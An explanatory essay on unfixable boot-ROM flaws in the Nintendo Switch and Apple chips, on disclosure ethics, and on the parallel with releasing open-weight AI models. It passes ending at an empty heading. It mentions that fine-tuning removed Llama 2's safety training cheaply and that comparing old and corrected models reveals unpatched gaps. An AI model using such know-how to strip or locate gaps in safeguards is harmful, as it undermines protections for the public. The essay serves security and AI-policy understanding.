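# Hardware flaws that no update can fix, and what they teach about releasing AI model weights

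## Why some shipped flaws cannot be fixed

An unfixable hardware flaw is a mistake in a chip or device that the maker cannot correct in units it has already sold. Makers fix most mistakes in computing products by sending out an update over the internet. But some of the code in a modern chip sits in memory that cannot be rewritten after manufacture, so a mistake there lasts as long as the chip does. Early Nintendo Switch consoles and iPhones from the 4S to the X have flaws of this kind. Certain pacemakers are a milder case, because a correction exists but a clinician has to install it one patient at a time. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar limit when they publish a model for anyone to download, because they cannot recall the copies.

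### How a device starts

This code is firmware, the software stored inside a device to run its hardware. Almost all electronic devices contain some. It is often there permanently, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's 2017 draft guidelines list the graphics chip, disk drive, network card and even some fans and power supplies among the computer parts that may run their own firmware.

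When someone switches on a phone, the processor cannot start with the operating system, which is large, sits in separate storage and may have been altered by an attacker. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone's processor first runs the boot ROM (read-only memory), a much smaller program that the factory builds into the silicon when it makes the chip. Apple calls this program SecureROM.

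The boot ROM contains Apple's public key. Apple keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign its software. A signature is a number that only the private key can produce for that exact software, and anyone with the public key can check it. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next program, a loader named iBoot, and runs iBoot only if the signature is valid. (Phones with an A9 or older chip have one more loader between the boot ROM and iBoot.) iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way. Apple can replace iBoot and everything after it with an ordinary update, because the boot ROM accepts any new version with a valid signature.

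If a check fails, the phone stops and stays in a rescue mode until its owner connects it to a computer and restores the factory settings. On older iPhones, the boot ROM provides one such mode for when it cannot load even the first loader. This mode has to work when everything later in the boot sequence is broken, so the boot ROM needs code that accepts data over a cable from an unknown computer. This extra code is rather exposed to attack, and nobody can correct it later.

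Nothing runs before the boot ROM, so nothing checks it. Engineers call a component in this position the root of trust because every later security check relies on its being correct. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* says such components "must be secure by design". The reason, according to the 2017 draft, is that nobody can detect a root of trust misbehaving. If a boot ROM accepts a forged loader, the forger controls the whole device, since the forged loader can go on to accept a forged operating system.

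### What makers gain and lose by using silicon

Putting this first step in silicon protects it from malicious software. Software that takes over a phone may be able to change files, settings and perhaps even a loader in rewritable memory, but it cannot change the boot ROM, so the phone still runs its original factory code first each time it starts.

The alternative is a root of trust that the maker can update. The NIST draft allows this, but its conditions suggest how much can go wrong. The device must verify a signature on every update, which means storing keys. The maker wants a way to replace those keys in case its signing key is stolen, but replaceable keys are easier to tamper with. The device must also reject old versions with known holes, even though the maker signed them, or an attacker will reinstall one. And it must survive a power cut halfway through an update. Everything else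 then depends on the code that verifies the updates, and if that code can be updated too, something else must verify it. A maker can reasonably end this regress with a block of read-only memory.

The draft describes the protection of read-only code as strong but gives its drawback as "the inability to update the code to fix bugs and patch vulnerabilities". It advises manufacturers to weigh the two carefully and leaves the decision to them.

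Chips also have fuses, which fall between fixed and rewritable memory. A fuse is a switch that the factory can set only once, permanently fixing a setting or a key. In *Defusing the Qualcomm Dragon*, Thomas describes 16 kilobytes of fuses in a Qualcomm phone chip. Drawing partly on leaked documents, he concludes that they hold most of the chip's configuration and the main keys for verifying start-up. Fuses let a maker produce identical chips and decide later which software each will accept.

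Fuses can even carry small corrections to a boot ROM if someone burns them in time. The Switch's chip supported this, but the factory also burned a fuse that put the chip into its production state. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, which reported the console's flaw to the chip's maker, Nvidia, explains that this cut off access to the fuses a correction would have needed. Temkin had no solution to offer for consoles already in people's homes, but the factory could still correct new ones. Such a hardware revision, meaning a later production run or chip design without the flaw, protects future buyers but not the installed base, the units already in use.

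### How far an update can reach

How long a flaw stays open depends heavily on whether a fix can reach the devices already in use. In the worst case, no update can fix the flaw, as with the iPhone flaw made public in 2019. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, knew of no practical solution. They wrote that only replacing the phone with one that has a different chip guarantees immunity.

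In other cases an update exists, but it has to be installed on each device in person. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) describes devices with weaknesses that could let an attacker change the pacing commands. The corrected firmware was ready and took about three minutes to install, but the patient had to be present (American Hospital Association, 2017). At three minutes each, updating 465,000 pacemakers would take more than 23,000 hours, not counting travel or waiting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised doctors to discuss the update at each patient's next regular appointment, so the fix could spread only as fast as patients came in for check-ups.

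Abbott's recall was a firmware update, though the headline's word "recalls" may suggest that the products were sent back. Under the federal rules in *Title 21* of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a recall means that a firm takes back or corrects a product already on sale that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law. Correction includes repair, adjustment, relabelling and even monitoring the patient, all without moving the product.

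Recalls of this sort are nearly always voluntary, according to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, although the agency can order one in rare cases. A maker has to know where its products went to carry out a recall, and the FDA wants firms to keep distribution records that let them locate the affected products. It also wants firms to check afterwards that the people who received those products got the notice and acted on it. For the strictest grade of check, the firm contacts every recipient.

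Even when an update exists and is easy to install, users may decline it. The NIST draft distinguishes between an update's authenticity and its authorisation. An update is authentic if the device can verify where it came from and that nobody has altered it, which normally depends on the manufacturer. Authorisation is permission to install the update, which normally comes from the owner. A manufacturer can therefore prove that an update is authentic and still have no power to install it. In a company, the owner may be an IT department that updates every machine remotely without asking the people who use them. At home, the owner is usually the user, who can keep postponing the update.

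Declining an update is sometimes reasonable, and the situations overlap. The pacemaker update required a visit and was also optional. The FDA asked doctors and patients to decide whether its benefits outweighed its risks for the particular patient.

When a flaw cannot be corrected, or has not been corrected yet, the component can only be protected from outside. NIST defines a *compensating security control* as a protection of comparable strength that an organisation uses in place of a recommended one it cannot apply. The term can be extended to protections for a flawed component. For example, if an attacker must hold a device to exploit it, keeping the device in a locked room is a compensating control. The flaw remains, so the device is vulnerable whenever the room is left unlocked.

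### Models that anyone can download

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and once it ends they determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The term is narrower than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private.

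The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes seven levels of access to AI models. They range from models that outsiders cannot use at all, to models available through an application or programming interface, to models with downloadable weights, and finally to models released with their weights, data and code. According to the report, the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

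A safeguard is meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on what users send and what comes back, or monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can add abilities, and people use it to adapt models to legal drafting, medical notes or languages that large developers neglect. It can also remove safeguards from the weights. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without spoiling its performance, according to *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

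Hosted and downloaded models differ mainly in whose computer they run on. A hosted model runs on its operator's machines, and users send it requests. If the operator discovers a flaw, it can replace the model or tighten a filter, and every user then gets the changed version. Users can't refuse the change or keep the old version, even if the change breaks something they had built.

Users can run a downloaded model wherever they choose, so their data can stay private and researchers can keep studying the same model for years. But the developer does not see their requests, and the model has filters around it only if the user installs them. NTIA concluded that the measures operators use against people who bypass a hosted model's safeguards, such as screening user inputs, are unreliable once the weights are widely available.

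Hosting a model lets its operator correct flaws only while the weights stay on the operator's machines. If someone stole the weights, the operator would lose that ability, and the thief would hold a copy as permanent as any published one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that a developer cannot recall model weights it has deliberately released. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who can find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Businesses that have built the model into their own products also inherit its flaws.

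They also point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. A boot ROM physically cannot be rewritten, but a developer can publish a better version of a model. The old file will still work for anyone who prefers it. Published weights are therefore most like devices whose owners may decline an update, except that the person who declines may be the one the developer hoped to stop.

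A developer deciding whether to publish weights is therefore in a similar position to a chip maker about to send a boot ROM to the factory. Chip makers have long made such decisions, sometimes badly. Of the lessons from devices that nobody could fix, heavier testing before release seems likely to apply to weights. Recall seems a poor fit, because it depends on knowing where the units are, and a developer has no list of everyone who holds a copy.

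## The Nintendo Switch flaw of 2018

In April 2018, hobbyists published a way to run any software they liked on the Nintendo Switch consoles then in people's homes. The Switch, on sale since March 2017, normally runs only software that Nintendo has approved. The flaw was in the boot ROM of its main chip, the Tegra X1, which Nvidia supplied. Katherine Temkin, who reported the flaw to Nvidia, called her method of using it Fusée Gelée, French for "frozen rocket". The public catalogue of security flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2018-6242. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), an attacker needs access to the device's USB port and a way to restart it in recovery mode.

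The Switch was the best-known product with the flaw. Temkin believed that the flaw affected every Tegra chip older than the X2. These chips were also in Nvidia's Shield devices, Google's Pixel C tablet and some of Cisco's meeting-room equipment.

### The missing limit

A Tegra chip enters recovery mode when it cannot start normally or when someone forces it to. The hacking group fail0verflow, which independently found the flaw, writes in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that factories also use this mode to install a device's first software. As on older iPhones, the code for this mode is in the boot ROM. Nvidia left the mode in finished products but required a valid signature on every recovery command. An outsider could therefore connect a cable and send data, but the chip was supposed to reject anything the maker had not signed.

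The error was in the code that answers routine questions from a computer connected by USB, such as a request for the device's status. The correct answer to a status request is two bytes long. The computer also states the largest answer it will accept, and under the USB standard the device should send that many bytes or as many as it has, whichever is less. Temkin found that the Tegra code usually did this, but in a few cases, including one form of the status request, it used the computer's figure as the length of the answer. A computer could ask for up to 65,535 bytes, and the boot ROM would copy that many into a space meant for far fewer.

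In Temkin's reconstruction, the code compared the two lengths only after copying the data. In the faulty cases, it had already set one length equal to the other, so the comparison could not have caught anything.

Programmers call this kind of mistake a buffer overflow. The extra data runs past the end of its space and overwrites whatever is stored next. Often this only crashes the program, but here the data could reach the stack, an area of memory that keeps track of the processor's current task and holds the address where it continues when the task is finished. Someone who can change that address can choose what the processor runs next.

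Most modern systems have defences that make such a mistake harder to exploit, but the Tegra boot ROM had none of the usual ones. Many programs put a check value on the stack and stop if it has changed. Temkin supposed that Nvidia left this check out to keep the code simple and save scarce memory. Operating systems also tend to prevent the processor from running data as code, and they change the memory layout from one start to the next. In the boot ROM, data anywhere in the relevant memory could run as code, and the layout was always the same.

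The timing of the signature check made the flaw worse. The boot ROM received a whole recovery command, including any program attached to it, before it checked the signature. If an attacker triggered the overflow in the short period before the check, the processor ran the unsigned program already in memory and never reached the check, so the attacker did not need to forge a signature or steal Nintendo's key.

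The attack happened before the chip blocked access to its secrets, which it normally does when the boot ROM finishes running. So the attacker's program could read the keys in the chip's fuses as well as take over the console. Temkin judged that the flaw compromised the whole root of trust.

Nobody could use the flaw over the internet, a large practical limit it shared with checkm8, the iPhone flaw of 2019. For this reason, Daring Fireball's *Nvidia Tegra Flaw Allows Nintendo Switch to Be Jailbroken* (2018) argued that Nintendo was not facing a "nightmare scenario". The user also had to repeat the procedure over USB each time the console started. For most owners, the risk from strangers was small. The owners themselves were best placed to use the flaw, and much of what followed was a dispute between them and Nintendo.

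### A repair that worked only in the factory

Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page on a wiki that Switch hobbyists maintain, describes how the chip's fuses can correct its boot ROM. When the chip starts, the boot ROM reads the correction from the fuses and sets up a circuit that supplies replacement data whenever the processor reads certain locations in the ROM. This keeps the processor from acting on the mistake, which remains in the silicon.

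The factory was already using these corrections, which are known as ipatches. Switchbrew lists the ipatches from a Switch console. The last four were exclusive to the Switch, and the rest were common in other products with the same chip. Temkin recommended adding one or more ipatches to limit the length of the answers. So the flaw was probably fairly easy to repair in any console that the factory had not finished.

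It was impossible for a finished console because of the production fuse described earlier. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws* explains that once the factory has burned this fuse, the hardware can burn only a small reserved group of other fuses.

Temkin did not think Nvidia should have left the mechanism open, although the closed fuse made the flaw she discovered permanent. In answers that Kotaku Australia quoted, she wrote that if people could apply patches after sale, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could write their own and bypass the console's security for good. Accepting only signed patches would partly meet this objection, but it would require the extra keys and checking code that any updatable root of trust needs.

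The US research organisation MITRE publishes a catalogue of threats to embedded devices. Its entry *TID-220* cites research on the Switch's chip and warns that owners may have to replace devices that have such flaws.

Some products could be protected without being replaced. Cisco (2018) had used the chip in several meeting-room video systems, and on 20 June it announced software updates that permanently disable recovery mode. Reinstalling older software does not bring the mode back. The faulty code is still in those chips, but attackers can no longer reach it, so disabling the mode is a fairly strong compensating control. Cisco sent the updates to the units it managed through the cloud, while customers who ran their own systems had to install them. Disabling recovery mode presumably also removed a way to rescue broken units.

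It is unclear whether Nintendo could have done the same. Cisco did not explain how its update worked. A console is also a harder case than a screen in a company's meeting room, because many owners want to modify their consoles and some of them would have declined the update.

Toradex, which sells small computer modules that other firms build into their products, had less to protect. In *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018), the company told customers that it planned no action. It pointed out that the flaw mattered only to those who used secure boot, the start-up signature checks that the flaw let attackers bypass.

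### How the flaw became public

Switchbrew dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits it first to fail0verflow and a hacker known as shuffle2. It then names four other people or teams who found the flaw independently, one of them Temkin and her Switch hobbyist group, ReSwitched, and adds "many others". fail0verflow called the bug "so obvious" that someone would inevitably release it.

The two groups that planned to publish the flaw warned different companies first. fail0verflow told Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and allowed 90 days before publication. That period was to end on 25 April, so it must have begun around 25 January. Temkin reported the flaw to Nvidia, and SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in NVIDIA Tegra Chipsets Allows for Code Execution* adds that Nintendo also received a warning and that she accepted no reward. She planned to publish on 15 June or as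 soon as another group released a working exploit, whichever came first.

A rival group called Team Xecuter had announced that it would sell a product for modifying the Switch, apparently based on the same flaw or an equivalent one. Temkin cited this in her report to Nvidia as a reason for prompt publication.

Someone leaked the flaw anonymously on 23 April, two days before fail0verflow's deadline. Temkin then published her report and her working code. In The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, she said her agreement with Nvidia freed her from the June date if any other research group disclosed the flaw. fail0verflow published its own version, together with a copy of the Linux operating system adapted for the Switch, and complained that its write-up wasn't ready. TechCrunch reported that the leak seemed to surprise none of the hobbyists, among whom the flaw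 had been "something of an open secret".

### Whether to publish what nobody can fix

Security researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until the maker has prepared an update and users have had time to install it. Switch owners were never going to get such an update, so there was arguably nothing to wait for.

Temkin argued for publication because several groups already knew about the flaw and one meant to sell it. Silence would hide it from the public but not from people who might misuse it. Publication would let users judge their own risk and, where possible, move to another device. After the leak she went further, telling The Register that once someone has shared an unfixable exploit, even in an underground forum, malicious people can study it and build on it. At that point, she preferred everyone to have the details.

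The record supports her on the main fact. At least five people or teams independently found the same mistake, and it became public before June, so any plan that relied on keeping it secret for long would have failed.

But owners can be warned about the flaw without being given a working exploit. To judge the risk, they need to know which devices have the flaw, that an attacker must hold the device, and that no update will fix it. Almost none of them need the code. It most benefits people who could never have written it themselves, and TechCrunch expected someone to package it in a simple program for ordinary users before long. An exploit for a flaw that has a fix becomes less useful as people update, but a boot ROM exploit works for as long as the flawed devices do. That seems a good reason to be more careful with it than with most exploits.

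Delaying disclosure also had some value, even though consoles already sold couldn't be fixed. It gave the factory time to correct new consoles and other companies time to protect their own products. Cisco's update came out eight weeks after the leak and five days after Temkin's original disclosure date. Cisco knew of no malicious use in the meantime, but its customers spent those eight weeks with no protection against a public exploit.

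Opponents of publication could also point to piracy and cheating. In the week of the release, GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare* warned that cheating might become widespread in Nintendo's online games. By July, KitGuru's *Patched Switch consoles reportedly appearing at retail to eradicate Tegra X1 exploit* reported that Team Xecuter's software, SX OS, had enabled piracy and that hackers had appeared in the online game *Splatoon 2*. Not all such stories were reliable. Kotaku Australia looked into a claim that a child had seen a pornographic player picture in a Mario game. Members of a hobbyist forum said the person behind the story was trolling, though they accepted that some users had set such pictures.

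It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Temkin's decision. Team Xecuter had been working on a Switch product since soon after the console's launch, according to the IPR Center (2022), a US government body that coordinates action against piracy and counterfeiting. The group would very likely have sold one whatever she did.

She also had a stake in the matter. She was developing Atmosphère, free replacement software for the Switch that relied on the flaw, and she openly hoped to make Team Xecuter's business less profitable. Free software may have taken sales from the group, but the IPR Center still put its revenue from modification devices at tens of millions of dollars.

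The private warning to Nvidia did most of the good, since only Nvidia and its customers could change the hardware still to be made. Publishing the code after the leak probably added little to the harm the leak had done. The original plans are harder to defend. fail0verflow planned to release a working exploit on 25 April whether or not anyone else had released one, and Temkin planned to do so by mid-June. Both were betting that someone with worse intentions would develop an exploit first, and they may have been right. Someone who finds a new way to strip the safeguards from a published AI model faces a similar decision, because the developer cannot correct the copies and others may be close to finding the same method.

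### What Nintendo and Nvidia did next

Neither company said much in public. Nvidia published a security notice but declined to comment to The Register, and Nintendo told TechCrunch that it had "nothing to announce on this topic". Much of what outsiders know about the companies' response therefore comes from the hobbyists, who tested new consoles as they bought them.

On 10 July 2018 a well-known Switch hacker, SciresM, wrote that some newly bought consoles no longer had the flaw. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported this two days later. According to KitGuru, buyers in the United States and Asia also found consoles without the flaw. SciresM thought the factory had probably added new ipatches, as Temkin had recommended.

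The new consoles arrived with version 4.1.0 of Nintendo's system software. GameRevolution noted that version 5.0.0 had come out in March 2018. This weakly suggests that the factory began making the correction before the flaw became public in April. The evidence is weak because a factory may keep installing an old version for some time. If the correction did begin before April, the private reports had already achieved what a delay could achieve for new Switch consoles.

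The older software, version 4.1.0, was open to a different attack called déjà vu, and SciresM advised anyone who wanted a hackable console to avoid updating it. Déjà vu relied on a flaw in software that Nintendo could replace. By Switchbrew's account, Nintendo partly fixed the flaw in version 6.0.0 and fully fixed it in version 8.0.0. Early consoles with these updates were no longer open to déjà vu, but they were still open to Fusée Gelée.

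In April, Daring Fireball put the number of early consoles at 14 million or more. By July it was nearly 20 million, according to a forum user cited in TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units*. These figures are too rough to show how many flawed consoles Nintendo sold in between.

A later, more thorough hardware revision, not yet on sale in July 2018, used a new version of the chip that hobbyists knew by the codename Mariko. Switchbrew lists this revision as the first Switch model with a corrected boot ROM. It also fixed several other hardware flaws that hobbyists had found, including another missing check in the boot ROM, in the code that restores memory settings when the console wakes from sleep.

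When Nintendo launched the Switch in 2017 with Nvidia's X1 chip, Nvidia had already produced a newer chip, the X2, without the USB mistake. Switchbrew records that the X2 had its own fix, and The Register dates that chip to 2016. This does not prove that Nvidia knew about the flaw in the X1, because engineers can remove a mistake without noticing it when they rewrite code.

For consoles already sold, Nintendo relied on its control of its online services. These run on its own computers, so it can refuse to let a console connect. Hackers began to report bans on 19 May 2018, according to TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hackers are being banned from online services*. The reason for the first bans is uncertain, but some of those affected suspected that Nintendo had caught them downloading console updates to a PC to study them.

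In June, SciresM, who was among those banned, worked out that every game cartridge and every digital copy has its own certificate. Nintendo can check whether a digital copy belongs to the account playing it, and a pirated copy fails the check. Kotaku Australia reported his conclusion that for digital games "Nintendo actually perfectly prevents online piracy". Game Developer's *Following hardware exploit, Nintendo bans Switch consoles with pirated games* (2018) described his post as a warning to other users against piracy.

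Such bans are a compensating control, and they don't stop pirates who play only offline. Nintendo also can't necessarily tell that someone has used the flaw. fail0verflow pointed out that an owner could run Linux from a separate memory card without changing the console's own storage, and that existing software had no way to detect this. Nintendo could, however, detect a pirated game once its player went online.

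Legal action against the sellers took longer. US law bans the sale of devices for getting round copy protection. The FBI arrested Gary Bowser, a Canadian member of Team Xecuter, in 2020. He was convicted of the federal crimes of conspiracy and trafficking in such devices, and in February 2022 a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. GamesIndustry.biz's *Gary Bowser sentenced to over three years in prison over Switch hacks* calls him the group's leader, but the Department of Justice (2022) describes him as its public voice and principal salesperson. Prosecutors also charged Max Louarn, a French national, and Yuanning Chen, a Chinese national, but neither was in US federal custody when Bowser was sentenced.

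Bowser agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle a civil suit, according to Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes*. The US Attorney estimated that Team Xecuter had caused game companies over $65 million in losses. Nintendo also pursued smaller sellers. One of them, Uberchips, settled for $2 million in an Ohio court, York University reported.

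These cases made the trade riskier, but they came years after the devices had gone on sale and could not affect free software that anyone could download.

### Owners who welcomed the flaw

Many Switch owners welcomed the flaw. They had bought a capable portable computer that ran only what Nintendo allowed, and now they could run other software on it. TechCrunch mentioned people who wanted to back up their saved games, add features to the system or run emulators, which are programs that imitate older consoles. Others wanted to run Linux. The same flaw also helped people who wanted to play games without paying for them.

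Because of this demand, some buyers preferred early consoles to corrected ones. In July 2018, buyers on one forum began compiling serial numbers to work out which units had the correction. If Nintendo had offered to exchange flawed consoles for corrected ones, the people most interested in using the flaw would have had good reason to keep theirs. Some patients have likewise wanted to keep insulin pumps with a known security flaw.

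The flaw was also useful for repairs. A device with damaged start-up software may not run the tools that could restore it, because its owner has no key to sign them. fail0verflow noted that the flaw could be used to revive almost any Tegra device whose hardware was intact. In *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, Lu (2022) described doing this with an Nvidia streaming box that no longer started. The flaw let him switch off the signature check that had blocked the repair.

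## Apple's flaws of 2019 and 2026

On 27 September 2019, seventeen months after the Switch flaw became public, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to take control of every iPhone model from the 4S to the X. It exploits a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Certain iPads, Apple Watches, iPod touches and Apple TVs are vulnerable too, according to Hatleback and colleagues. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote the same day, in *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, that the last public exploit of this kind dated from 2010. The firm urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to an iPhone with an A12 chip or newer.

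On 18 June 2026, the research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13. People who had followed the 2019 advice and kept their phones now had ones with a different permanent flaw. The advice was still sound, because it had protected them from public boot ROM exploits for almost seven years.

### The error behind checkm8

A program borrows a block of memory and gives it back when it is done, so that other parts of the program can use the space. A use-after-free error occurs when the program gives the block back but keeps its address and later writes there again. By then the space may hold other data, which the program overwrites.

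The error in Apple's boot ROM was in the rescue mode that accepts software over a cable. An analysis on Habr, a Russian site for programmers, traced it on an iPhone 7. When the mode starts, the boot ROM sets aside 2,048 bytes for incoming data. The connected computer specifies how much it will send, and the boot ROM records that length and the address of the space. It clears both records once all the data has arrived. When the mode ends, the boot ROM frees the space, and if it still has no software it can start, it enters the mode again. But the code didn't clear the records if the mode ended with a transfer unfinished, so the next session began with an address left over from the previous one.

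The leftover address was almost harmless by itself. The boot ROM allocates memory in the same order each time, so the new space is normally in the same place as the old one. axi0mX also needed a memory leak, a smaller mistake in which the boot ROM fails to free a few blocks. The leak changed the layout, so the old address pointed to data that helped determine what the processor would run next. An engineer who noticed the leak might well have ignored it, because wasting a little memory rarely matters in a program that runs for a few moments.

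Checkm8 relies on several bugs, which may explain why it does not work on newer chips. iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained* quotes axi0mX as saying that his method combined multiple bugs, some of them not serious, and that Apple had fixed some of them in newer phones. He knew only that he couldn't get it to work on them. Trail of Bits wrote more firmly that Apple had patched the flaw in the A12 and A13.

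### A repair that showed where to look

axi0mX found the flaw by studying a repair. In the summer of 2018 Apple released a test version of iOS 12, and he compared its iBoot, the loader that runs after the boot ROM, with an earlier one. Researchers call this patch diffing. They line up two versions of a program, find the places where they differ and work out what mistake each change corrects. The method works on finished programs, without the maker's source code. In this case some source code was in circulation too: Habr mentions that code for iBoot and the boot ROM had leaked that February.

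iBoot and the boot ROM share most of their code, including the part that handles USB. The mistake that Apple had just removed from iBoot was therefore still in the boot ROM of every iPhone then on sale, where Apple could not remove it.

Phones with the A12 went on sale that September, so Apple must have finalized the chip's boot ROM before or around the time the iOS 12 beta appeared. It probably fixed the flaw in its next phones' chips and in its current phones' loader as part of the same work.

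More than a year passed between the flaw's discovery and its publication. On the day axi0mX published it, a hacker called littlelailo said he had found the same flaw in March, and he posted a matching description. Anyone else who compared the two versions of iBoot could also have found it, and some of them would have had good reasons to keep quiet.

Any maker that can fix a flaw in a successor while the old version stays in use faces this problem, and all its options are poor. It can leave the flaw in the part it can update, which avoids drawing attention to the older part but leaves both open to anyone who finds the flaw another way. It can hide the fix among unrelated changes, which may delay discovery, though axi0mX found Apple's fix even though it was one change in a new version of a whole operating system. Or it can fix the flaw and assume from that day that outsiders know about it in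 the old version.

That last course seems the most realistic, but it is unfair to owners of the old version. The repair protects only buyers of the new version, and it makes someone more likely to discover the flaw in the old one. The maker can reduce this harm by planning for discovery before it ships the repair. It can strengthen whatever surrounds the old part, prepare a warning for owners and stop building the old part into new products.

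Developers of open-weight models create a similar opening when they publish a corrected version. Anyone can give the old and new models the same request. If only the new one refuses, the developer has probably found a problem that remains in every copy of the old one.

### A pointer that moves too far back

The 2026 flaw begins in the USB controller, the circuit that handles USB in Apple's chips. According to Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), this controller is a standard design from the supplier Synopsys. It writes incoming data directly into memory, without passing it through the main processor, and keeps the address for its next write in a register, a small internal store.

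Every USB request begins with a setup packet, which under the USB standard contains exactly eight bytes of data. The controller stores up to three of these packets in a row, in 24 bytes of space. After storing each packet, it moves the address it writes to forward by the number of bytes written. When a fourth packet arrives, the controller returns to the start of the space by subtracting 24 from the address.

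When the packets are the proper length, the address moves forward by eight bytes three times and then back by 24, returning to the beginning of the space. But the controller also accepts shorter packets, which can take up only four bytes each. Three of those move the address forward by 12 bytes, and the controller still moves it back by 24, leaving it 12 bytes before the beginning of the space. Each further round moves it back another 12, so after ten rounds the controller is writing 120 bytes too early, over memory that other parts of the boot ROM are using.

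Programmers call this a buffer underflow. It is the reverse of the Switch's overflow, in which data ran past the end of its space. Checking that every setup packet was eight bytes long would have prevented it. So would saving the starting address and returning to it, instead of calculating it by subtraction.

### Why two generations of chips were open to it

Paradigm Shift believes the mistake is in the controller itself and may therefore exist in many other products. Whether an attacker can use it depends on the software and settings around the controller, and these changed from one Apple chip to the next.

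The A11 is safe because its USB driver, the code that operates the controller, resets the address to its original value after each packet, so the controller's error never builds up. The driver on the A12 and A13 no longer does this.

Nobody outside Apple seems to know why. Checkm8 stopped working with the A12, so Apple had changed at least some boot ROM code since the A11. The reset may have disappeared in the same round of changes, which would mean that the work that removed one permanent flaw helped to create another, but this is only a guess.

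The A12 and A13 also lacked a second protection. Apple's chips contain a unit called a DART, which can restrict where a component such as the USB controller writes in main memory. The boot ROMs of the A12 and A13 left the DART in bypass mode for USB, so the controller could write wherever its address pointed. Paradigm Shift found that the A14 and later chips appear to configure the DART correctly. The controller in those chips may still miscalculate, but the DART should block the stray writes.

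Either protection would have been enough to stop the attack. The two Apple flaws affect the chips as follows.

| Chip | iPhones | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | 8 and X | Vulnerable | Protected because the driver resets the address |
| A12 | XS and XR | Not known to work | Vulnerable |
| A13 | 11 and second-generation SE | Not known to work | Vulnerable |
| A14 and later | 12 onwards | Not known to work | Appears protected by memory isolation |

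The last row deserves some caution, because the A12 also looked safe in 2019. Researchers had published no boot ROM exploit for it, and for several years that was the best evidence that it was safe.

Other defences made the A13 harder to attack but did not stop the attack. Paradigm Shift found it straightforward to take over the processor on the A12. The A13 introduced a cryptographic check on some of the stored addresses that determine where the processor continues, so an attacker could not simply overwrite one. The researchers needed a longer chain of steps to get round this and other checks. Apple's defences went further than those of the Switch's boot ROM, which had nothing comparable, but they could not make up for the incorrect setting in the DART.

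The flaw also affects the S4 and S5 chips in Apple's watches. Paradigm Shift thought an attack was possible in principle on the A12X and A12Z, which are found in some iPad Pros, but did not build one.

### Old chips in new products

Apple often puts an older chip into a cheaper new product, so devices with a permanent flaw stay on sale after a successor chip has corrected it. In September 2019 iMore identified the new 10.2-inch iPad and the seventh-generation iPod touch, both with the A10, as the only current devices vulnerable to checkm8. Trail of Bits also counted the iPhone 8. The iPad is the most awkward case for Apple because the company released it with the flaw more than a year after correcting that flaw in iBoot.

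Trail of Bits did not expect Apple to correct the older chips still in production. Apple would have needed new masks, the templates from which a factory prints the circuits, and it had not made new ones for the iPhone 4 after the 2010 exploit. Nintendo's factory could correct the Switch's boot ROM more easily, by burning fuses in otherwise identical chips.

The same thing happened with the A13. *Magnet Forensics sues former contractor for leaking iPhone exploit* (2026), a post on the Privacy Guides forum, lists the ninth-generation iPad among the devices with chips vulnerable to usbliter8. Apple launched that iPad with an A13 in 2021, about a year after its first phones with the A14. This does not show that Apple knew about the later flaw, because it may have configured the A14's memory isolation as a general improvement without realising what the older setting allowed.

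By June 2026 Apple had long stopped selling the affected iPhones new, so a hardware revision could no longer protect many buyers. The larger issue was that Apple still supported some of these phones. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* (2026) stated in its headline that the affected chips were still running Apple's latest iOS. Among iPhones this was true only of those with the A13, because Apple had dropped the A12 models, the XS and XR, from iOS 26. The owner of an iPhone 11 could therefore install every update Apple offered and reasonably believe the phone was secure. Paradigm Shift told affected users that newer hardware was the most effective remedy, much as Trail of Bits had in 2019.

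### What an attacker still needs

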